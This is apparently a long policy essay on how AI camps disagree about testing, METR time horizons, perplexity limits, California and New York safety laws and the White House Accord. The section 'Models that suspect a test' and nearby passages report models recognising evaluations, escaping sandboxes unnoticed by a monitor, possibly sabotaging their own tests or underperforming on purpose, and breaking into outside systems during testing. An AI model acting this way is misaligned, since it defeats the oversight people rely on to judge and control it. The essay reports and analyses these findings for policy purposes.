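| 50% | 1.5 | 0 |

The value falls much faster for the worried camp, and reaches zero once the test misses more than two dangerous systems in nine. False alarms can instead make the test worthless to the first camp. If a test catches every dangerous system but also flags half of the safe ones, the first camp would put the chance of danger at only 18 percent after an alarm and go ahead anyway. The same test is worth 2 to the worried camp, because a clean result proves that the system is safe. More testing can therefore benefit one camp and not the other, depending on which mistakes the test makes.

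Whether a camp should support a test also depends on who acts on the result. If the first camp is in power and would otherwise let everything through, the second camp expects −14 without the test that catches half of dangerous systems and −5 with it, so it should support the test after all. But if restrictions are already in place and a new law would lift them for any system with a clean result, the second camp expects to go from 0 to −5. A safety advocate can therefore consistently support weak testing where companies can already release what they like and oppose the same testing where a clean result would lift restrictions.

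Accelerationists have the opposite problem. If the law required the government to restrict every system flagged by the test with false alarms, the first camp's expected score would fall from 6 to 4.5. Good's proof doesn't apply here because the government could not ignore the result.

### Results that come too late or change nothing

Waiting for a test result reduces the value of a safe system. If a perfect test takes so long that a safe system is worth only 6 by the time it comes out, the first camp expects 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 with the test and 6 without it, so it would rather skip the test. The second camp still expects 2.4 with the test, and would wait.

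Testing can also come too late to prevent harm. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models autonomously broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, thinks public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model will do damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training.

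Someone has to build a system before anyone can test it, and for a camp that would rather nobody built it, this is a serious flaw in the argument for testing. If the test is perfect but one dangerous system in ten does its damage during the test, the test's value to the second camp falls from 4 to 2.2, the same as if the test had missed one in ten.

Other results arrive before a decision but don't change it. Outside testers rely on companies to give them access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. Some testers now get days of access instead of weeks, through a single connection, shared with others, that limits how much they can run. If a company is going to release its model whatever the testers find, their work can't affect that decision, though it may still help with the next one.

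### The time-horizon evidence

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure how fast AI is improving. It is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

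The same update also tested judgment, and models did much worse. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. Neither side has to change its mind, because people who expect a takeoff can cite the doubling and those who don't can cite the judgment tasks.

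Statisticians have checked METR's time horizon trend and found it more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a straight line on METR's chart does not necessarily mean steady progress.

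A bigger dispute is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's AI use. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap may come from how Naam converts one measure into another, or from real tasks that nobody could have completed, but a gap this large is still a good reason not to base a law on time horizons alone.

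Earlier in November, METR published a study of whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and suggested that it might be doubling the pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, suggests instead that Anthropic may have had a one-off jump from a newer training method, as OpenAI did in 2024. On that reading, each company roughly doubled its pace once, and coding agents may have contributed little.

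Disagreement about how to read a test can divide people as much as disagreement about the danger. Suppose two people both think there is a 60 percent chance that a system is dangerous, and then see the same clean test result. If one thinks the test catches 90 percent of dangerous systems, that person's estimate falls to 13 percent and they go ahead. If the other thinks it catches half, their estimate falls only to 43 percent and they restrict the system. More results from the same test won't resolve their disagreement unless they also learn what share of dangerous systems it catches.

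### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different yardstick on November 22: perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, so lower is better. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, called loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, measured on the company's own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76. Pachocki puts the next range to watch at 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, companies would agree not to cross a limit until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone.

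Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Five months is little time to develop better monitoring, let alone pass a law.

The cause of the change is unclear. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the obvious explanation is that OpenAI was catching up: it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the fast rate may not last.

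Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but objected that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the scales aren't comparable.

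Kaplan's main objection seems right, and OpenAI's own data support it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although almost three years separate them. A limit on loss would have registered hardly any of the progress between them. Mowshowitz still considers the measure highly useful, and criticizes Anthropic, which says it prefers capability tests, for not naming a concrete alternative. A METR employee, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

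Both companies want an instrument but disagree about which one to use. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays on the subject names an outside body to check the numbers. Kaplan, by contrast, suggests independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Without outside checks, a company about to reach a limit would be checking its own numbers.

### Models that suspect a test

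An AI model may behave differently when it is being observed. On December 2, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published findings from its pre-release tests of AI models. In one test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

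A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving better because of it, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may already have been driving at the limit. But the finding makes a clean result harder to interpret, because a tester can no longer assume that the model would act the same way in ordinary use. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at recognising tests, the share of dangerous systems that a test catches will fall when catching them matters most. In the example, the camp at 60 percent would stop valuing the test well before the camp at 10 percent did.

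AISI also tested how well a second AI system could catch a model misbehaving. It told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running untrusted software, while the second system monitored their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a version without the model's usual safeguards.

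Reading a model's reasoning would help, but models now need to write less of it down. Without visible working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* adds that developers have used models to debug the systems that test them, so a misaligned model could sabotage its own test. It recommends preserving models' readable reasoning because much of what people know about models that deliberately underperform comes from reading it.

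These findings are a good example of useful information, because people who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still accept that a clean test result is weaker evidence than it was a year ago.

### Objections to mandatory testing and disclosure

Accelerationists can accept the calculation for a perfect test and still oppose a testing law, because real tests take money and time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that for a benchmark of fifty new tasks that each take a person 32 hours, just having two people attempt each task would require at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. If every developer had to pay for something like that, accelerationists' usual complaint about the burden on startups would apply. Public funding, or an exemption for small developers, would remove most of this objection.

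Delay is harder to deal with. In the earlier example, the camp that put danger at 10 percent would rather skip even a perfect test if waiting meant losing more than a third of the benefits. Accelerationists also have reason to suspect that a government that can require a test before release will use that power to block releases, since it can hold them up by testing slowly. A fixed deadline for the tester would help, provided the company can go ahead if the tester misses it. Safety advocates would then want the testing agency to have enough staff to meet the deadline.

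Hawks object that China can read whatever companies publish, an objection they might also raise to the joint statement. Companies make the same argument about their competitors. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI admitted that publishing its perplexity figures would help competitors, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

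Some tests could also help attackers. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would have had to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A leak from such a test would give criminals working break-in tools.

Classified testing, which hawks prefer, protects the information but makes it much less useful for settling arguments. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible, and someone who already doubted that AI was speeding up research has little reason to change their mind because of evidence they can't see. A reasonable compromise is to publish the conclusion and the kind of evidence behind it, and to let a few people the sceptics trust read the rest. METR did some of this by listing the important evidence that it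 could and could not discuss.

Research can sometimes avoid the dispute. *Nonpartisan AI safety* proposes working on questions that matter even if AI turns out not to be dangerous, such as how to stop an AI system from breaking the law while following a user's instructions, and how to find out why when one does. An accelerationist might give such research a low priority but would struggle to object to it.

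### Evidence first, or policy that produces evidence

Most people in AI policy say they want policy to follow the evidence. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that governments should also use policy to produce evidence, for instance by encouraging testing before release and protecting outside researchers. The case for this is strong because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and the companies that could produce it cheaply may not want to know what it shows. Companies can also keep the evidence they do have private. For example, OpenAI was tracking its loss figures by 2019, but outsiders could not study them until it chose to publish them.

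Calls for more evidence can become a reason to do nothing. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product", and the industry spent decades calling for more research on whether smoking causes cancer. An AI company could use the same tactic, opposing every rule while it supports more research.

Waiting for evidence also favours the camp that prefers the rule in force in the meantime. If companies may release models until somebody proves danger, the camp at 60 percent expects −14 from each release while the study goes on. If companies must prove safety first, the camp at 10 percent gives up 6. A bill that only commissions research therefore favours one camp, even though its supporters may describe it as neutral. It should at least state which rule applies until the results come in, and when the waiting ends.

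### Deciding the response in advance

One remedy is to agree on the response before anyone knows the result. Holden Karnofsky called such rules "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that ordinary users could not easily get that help. Camps that disagree about when a model will reach that point, or whether one ever will, can still accept the rule. A camp that thinks that point is decades away expects to give up very little by agreeing.

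A commitment of this kind keeps results from being ignored and makes unwelcome findings harder to reinterpret. It can apply to beliefs as well as laws. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, in a passage quoted in the Asterisk essay, that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their successors. Davidson and nostalgebraist could write down how fast they expect Anthropic's models to improve over the next year, since a one-off jump and a growing feedback loop should eventually look different.

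Choosing the condition is difficult. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to train (reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). A single larger model is enough to bring Anthropic under the law, but a rule that required a test of each model above the threshold could miss many of the models that mattered.

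A perplexity limit might stay useful for longer, but even with a precise limit such as 0.70, the people agreeing to it would not know which abilities they were forbidding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent safety advocate, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A condition that names the ability itself, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software without help, is easier to justify but harder to measure, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested.

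The response can be as hard to define as the condition. Pachocki's limits would stay in place until monitoring reached a milestone, but AISI's evidence suggests that monitoring is getting harder. If companies never reached the milestone, the limits would become an indefinite pause. A safety advocate might think that was right, but an accelerationist who had agreed to the limits expecting a few months' delay would feel cheated. The agreement should therefore state what happens if the milestone proves unreachable.

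The agreement should also cover unclear results, which are common. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold in its own policy for help with biological and similar weapons. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule this out. The company gave up fairly little by doing so, since it could still sell the model. If the agreed response were to stop training, each camp would have a strong interest in how the agreement treated an unclear result, and they would probably have to bargain over it because the test could not settle the question.

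## How goals weaken when every camp must accept them

Supporters of a strict rule can often win over objecting camps by weakening it. Dilution means weakening a goal until no camp that can block it still objects. It differs from vagueness because the final text may be clear to everyone.

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described this process in a 1980 book on international fisheries. His "law of the least ambitious program" applies when every significant party must agree to a measure and considers it only on its own merits. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, quote his conclusion that collective action will then be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

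### A strictness scale

Suppose a safety law can have any strictness from 0 (no law) to 10, and four camps will accept at most 2, 5, 8 and 9. If all four must agree, the strictest law they can pass is a 2.

Suppose also that even a lenient law does some good in mild worlds, by catching careless mistakes, but that in the dangerous world protection begins only at 6. The agreed law then helps in the mild worlds but does nothing in the dangerous one, where people need it most. A law at 8 might have performed acceptably in every world, so the search for consensus has removed the goal's scenario robustness. Anyone who stress-tested the proposal at 8 would have to test it again at 2, which is easy to forget when the law still has the same name.

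| Who must agree | Strictest law possible | Does it protect in the dangerous world? |
|---|---|---|
| All four camps | 2 | No |
| Any three | 5 | No |
| Any two | 8 | Yes |

A compromise law at 5 doesn't help, because it costs more to obey than a law at 2 and gives no more protection in the dangerous world. This assumes that protection starts suddenly. If each step up the scale prevented a few more accidents, a law at 2 would provide part of the benefit of a law at 8, and dilution would be much less serious. Incident reporting probably works this way, since half the reports are still useful, but a requirement to be able to shut a model down is closer to all or nothing.

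The strict camps may also have a minimum. If the camp at 9 would rather wait for a strong law than accept anything below 4, no level suits all four camps and no law passes.

### Who can block a law

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines "veto players" as the individuals or groups who must agree before the status quo can change. In the United States, they are the House, the Senate and the president, though a two-thirds vote in both chambers can override the president. Change generally becomes harder as the number of veto players grows or their positions move further apart.

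The number of veto players matters less than it seems, because adding one whose position lies between those of the others doesn't change the result. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". In the example, a fifth camp would leave the result at 2 if it accepted at most 3, but would lower it to 1 if it accepted at most 1.

Underdal later added that only parties whose participation is indispensable have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for instance, came into force without the United States. The camps in AI policy have no formal veto, so they can block a law only through someone who has one, such as a president, a governor or enough senators.

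Underdal expected the weakest proposal to win, whereas Tsebelis's theory suggests that existing policy tends to survive, whether it is weak or strong. Hovi and Sprinz illustrate this with the United Nations sanctions on Iraq. In 1990 a single sceptical permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked the sanctions, but once they were in force, a single permanent member that supported them could stop the Council from lifting them.

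The order of votes can matter too. Suppose two parties are choosing between a strict law and a weaker one. Each party prefers a different law, but both would rather have either law than none. If the weaker law comes up first, the party that wants the strict law can reject it, knowing that the other party will then accept the strict one. This wouldn't work on the camp at 2, which prefers no law to a strict one.

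### What California and New York removed

Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, which Newsom signed, so comparing their texts gives a good idea of what changed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Illegal if a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm | No ban |
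| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No such duty |
| Cloud companies | Had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model | No such duty |
| Safety plan | Write, publish with redactions, and follow | Much the same |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
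| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fines | For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

Most of the provisions that disappeared would have stopped a company from doing something or sent an outsider to check on it, while most of those that survived produce information. For a company that spent $500 million on computing power to train a model, a first serious violation could have cost $50 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. A draft of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 would have brought back outside audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed them before the final votes.

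The change in definitions has already mattered. SB 1047 counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That wording might well have covered the 2026 hack involving OpenAI that SB 53 missed, though OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the hack made critical harm more likely.

It is less clear that SB 1047 would have worked in the dangerous world. The developer would have made the first judgment about whether its own model was too risky, and by the final version the state could seek fines only after harm or an imminent threat. On the strictness scale, SB 1047 may have been a 5 rather than a 6. SB 53 also added regular summaries of the risks from a company's use of its own models. Hovi and Sprinz warn that it can be hard to compare the ambition of two programmes when one is stricter and the other covers more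 subjects, but SB 53 is fairly clearly the less ambitious bill overall.

Several people and companies viewed SB 53 more favorably than SB 1047. Anthropic had said that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs but had not formally endorsed it, and it later endorsed SB 53. Meta opposed SB 1047 and called SB 53 a positive step. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, praised the restraint of SB 53's drafters. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed both bills, so SB 53 is closer to what the governor would sign than to the minimum that every camp would accept.

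In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 also singles out models by size, so his stated objection can't fully explain why he vetoed the first bill and signed the second. SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December in return for a promise that the legislature would amend it. The original text banned companies from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.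 They also replaced a threshold based on a company's training spending with SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amended act.

New York kept the published safety plans and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's usual 15 days. The amendments also added an office within the state's financial regulator that can write rules for developers and charge them for its costs. The result was roughly as strict as California's law, and slightly stricter in places. California's law seems to have given Hochul a ready-made reason to weaken the bill, while making it awkward to go below California's standard.

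### The Insight Forums

In the autumn of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, with company heads, researchers, trade unions and civil rights groups. At the first one, he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and by his account everyone in the room raised a hand.

In May 2024, Schumer and three other senators, two of them Republicans, published a summary that called for spending on civilian AI research to rise to at least $32 billion a year. On most other subjects, it only encouraged committees to consider legislation. Arnold and Toner found few concrete recommendations in it beyond more investment, which they call the one government action that is "perennially popular with industry". Funding is easy to agree on in this kind of process because it places no duty on any participant.

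The forums are weaker evidence of dilution than the state laws, because there was no strict initial draft to compare with the summary. The senators may not have known yet what they wanted.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

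- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The Accord came after three signatories disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. It creates no new legal requirements, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A law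 was also looking less likely in Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

The original text had no deadlines. In December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The commitment on boards is softer. The companies only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external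 auditor*.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, then wait years for a report. The standards due in January are internal, so a company could meet them by writing down what it already does. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards but have not said when those will be ready.

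The Accord still goes further than SB 53 on outside audits. These were in SB 1047 but were dropped from SB 53, and under the Accord six companies have promised them to a president who opposes new regulation. Companies are most likely to keep the promise when audits demand little of them and their rivals are keeping it too. In a close race, a bad report could delay a company by months, so the company would have a strong reason to ignore it, and the Accord provides no penalty for doing so.

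The signatories disagree about what they signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. The next few months should provide some evidence of who is right. Amodei's description will look right if all six companies name their auditors, allow them to publish at least their conclusions, and adopt standards that change what the companies do. The evidence would be stronger if a company delayed a release because of an auditor's finding. If the companies miss the dates without consequence, or the auditors see only what the companies choose to show them, the Accord will look like a way of avoiding a law.

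The signatories were also a narrow group, made up of the companies that would have to follow the rules and a president who dislikes regulation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). These signatories may accept far weaker commitments than most voters would.

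### When a weaker law is better

A narrower law is sometimes better, because a weaker requirement that can be enforced may protect people more than a stronger one that nobody can apply. SB 1047 required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts would have had to work out for a technology with almost no settled practice. Developers who publish their models' weights also worried about being held responsible for what other people did with them. A duty to publish a plan and follow it is much easier to obey and to enforce.

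The camp that stops at 2 may also know of drawbacks that the others have missed, and its refusal would then be a reason to doubt that 8 was ever the right level. But camps also object to protect their own interests, and the two kinds of objection can look identical in a letter to a legislature.

One way to tell them apart is to check whether the amendment matches the complaint. Opponents said SB 1047 would hurt startups, and SB 53 addresses this by applying most of its duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Concern for startups can't explain why the legislature also removed the outside audit requirement for those large companies, which could easily afford audits. There may be other reasons, such as a shortage of qualified auditors, but a shortage would justify a later start date rather than no audits.

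### Tightening and stalling

The most common defence of a weak law is that legislators can strengthen it later. The best example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which in 1987 required governments to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. In 1990 governments agreed to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. The treaty lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all members. Substitutes were also becoming available, which made the stricter limits cheaper to meet.

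Without a rule like that, whoever kept the law at 2 can usually keep it there. Supporters can probably protect a weak law from repeal, much as permanent members of the Security Council could protect the sanctions on Iraq, but the law gets stronger only if the reluctant party changes its mind or loses its veto. European governments deadlocked in the late 1980s over catalytic converters for small cars, then agreed on an ambitious rule after majority voting replaced unanimity. Tsebelis describes the same change on a larger scale, in which the Single European Act brought in majority voting, hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years.

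American AI policy shows some signs of tightening. At least two ideas that California dropped are back in discussion. Outside audits appear in Newsom's September order to state agencies and in the FRONTIER Act, and a legal duty of care appears in the September Senate draft. New York's new office may be the most promising development, because it can write rules without another vote by the legislature.

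But none of these proposals is law yet, and the Senate has blocked others. In September 2026, Republican senator John Kennedy failed to get unanimous consent to advance the AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Around the end of the month, a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Democratic senator Mark Warner. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, adds that the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency.

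Unanimous consent lets the Senate skip its usual procedure, but any single senator can block it, so it is the purest case of Underdal's law in American politics. For the same reason, these failures are weak evidence of how the bills would do in an ordinary vote. Senators sometimes request consent they don't expect to get, to make an opponent object in public.

Legislators who accept a weak law as a first step can make the second step more likely by writing it into the law. SB 53 does this to a small extent by requiring a yearly review of its definitions, but the review only produces recommendations. A stronger provision would make audits mandatory after a certain date, or after a certain kind of incident, unless the legislature voted to stop them. The reluctant camp would then need a majority to keep the law weak, not just a veto. It would expect this, and might therefore refuse the first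 step.

### Package deals

Underdal's law assumes that the parties consider a measure only on its own merits. They can agree on a stronger measure than the law predicts by adding something else that the reluctant party wants.

If each of the four camps loses one point for every step a law goes above its limit, a law at 6 leaves the camp at 2 four points down and the camp at 5 one point down. A concession that gives the first camp five points and the second two leaves each one point ahead, and the camps at 8 and 9 get a law that works in the dangerous world. If the concession instead gives the first camp five points but takes two from the second, the second camp ends up three points down and refuses. A package has to compensate every camp whose limit it exceeds, and satisfying the most reluctant camp can make it harder to satisfy the next.

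Compensating a reluctant party's allies sometimes takes less than compensating the party itself. In the 1980s, Britain was the most reluctant government in European negotiations over pollution from large power plants. Other governments compensated its allies, and Britain, now isolated, eventually made concessions.

The bargain that Leicht favours, federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws, is a package of this kind, and it could produce a stricter federal law than any that accelerationists would accept alone. But it would also stop states from acting without the consent of Congress, as California and New York did. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf warned that governments which decide jointly are "doubly vulnerable", since they may fail to agree and may also have lost the power to act separately. If Congress overrode the states and then failed to update its own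 rules, the federal law would become outdated and neither level of government could strengthen it. Returning the power to the states whenever Congress missed a deadline for updating the law would reduce that risk and give accelerationists a reason to let the update pass.

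## Robust goals without strong political backing

When a goal has backers, legislators dilute it in bargaining. Other goals never get that far because no camp wants them enough to spend money or votes on them.

### Twenty options for Europe

In *AI Preparedness*, a 2026 study of what Europe should do about AI, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) judged the robustness of policies separately from their political feasibility. Seven staff members each assessed more than forty policy options against five futures. In Plateau, progress slows and capable models spread widely. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete and neglect safety. In Diplomacy, an accident or credible evidence of danger brings governments together. In Takeoff, AI automates its own research. The staff also scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, difficulty and political tractability,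 meaning how feasible the option was given current institutions, political appetite and the interests of those involved.

They kept twenty options that they thought did well across the futures, and published a tractability score for nineteen.

| Political tractability | Options |
|---|---|
| High (5) | Common EU rules for deploying AI; AI-powered cyber defence; promoting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI abroad; basic safety research; joint scientific programmes with other countries |
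| Middling (11) | Agile research agencies; AI experts in government; special zones for data centres; high-security data centres; research on making models harder to misuse; leverage from Europe's chip industry; public AI skills and tools for public deliberation; industries that AI companies cannot do without; clearer digital regulation; technology for verifying international agreements; a "CERN for AI", modelled on the physics laboratory |
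| Low (3) | Unified EU capital markets; tax bases that survive automation; less dependence on others for energy, materials and security |

The twentieth option, a partnership with countries such as Britain, Japan and India, has no scorecard. CFG considers the politics favourable for only about a quarter of the options it scored. It also considers the three options with low tractability among the hardest to carry out, and one of them, unified capital markets, is among the six it calls very urgent.

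These are rough judgments by seven colleagues at one institution, who did not poll the camps, governments or companies whose support the options would need. CFG's conclusion lists clearer regulation and chip leverage among the six very urgent options, but the scorecards rate both one step lower and instead rate hiring experts and making models harder to misuse as very urgent. The robustness assessments, which are in words rather than numbers, describe where each option would be most valuable. None names a future in which an option would do harm, although the staff were supposed to look for such cases.

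CFG says its selection also favoured robust, tractable measures over politically challenging ones, and that options facing prohibitive political barriers may be missing. The study therefore probably understates how many robust goals lack support.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a related gap among people outside the researchers' own organisation. The study used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey that maps experts' disagreements instead of trying to settle them. Twenty-nine European experts took part in mid-2024, mostly policymakers, academics and people from think tanks and campaign groups. Only about 22 of them answered the question about robust instruments of global AI governance by the end of the decade. Of those, 86 percent considered such instruments desirable and 28 percent, or six people, considered them likely.

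The experts were asked what they wanted, not how each policy would perform in different futures, so their answers are weaker evidence about robustness than CFG's study. Part of the gap may also reflect general pessimism about governments, since few experts expected severe restrictions on larger and more capable models either, though only about half wanted them. Two of the 22 people in the first round came from industry, so the survey provides little evidence about what companies would resist.

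### Why sound goals lack champions

Some goals impose large costs on a few people and give small benefits to many. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose that unified capital markets would be worth €20 a year to each of 400 million Europeans, and would cost a thousand firms that profit from national rules €1 million each. The benefits would total €8 billion and the costs €1 billion, but a person who stands to gain €20 has little reason to lobby a minister.

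The benefits would come mostly through investment. According to CFG, European pension funds put 0.018 percent of their assets into venture capital, compared with 1.9 percent in the United States, and a unified market would make it easier for AI companies to raise money across borders. But governments would have to harmonise insolvency laws and financial rules that are entrenched in 27 countries.

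Common rules for deploying AI face a similar patchwork of national laws, but CFG gives them a high tractability score. One mechanism it suggests is the "28th regime", an optional set of EU rules that companies could use instead of national ones. Countries would keep their own rules, so those who depend on those rules would have less reason to oppose the change. The idea also has an organised campaign behind it, EU Inc, with more than 22,000 signatories. In January 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a version that would let people register a company online within 48 hours.

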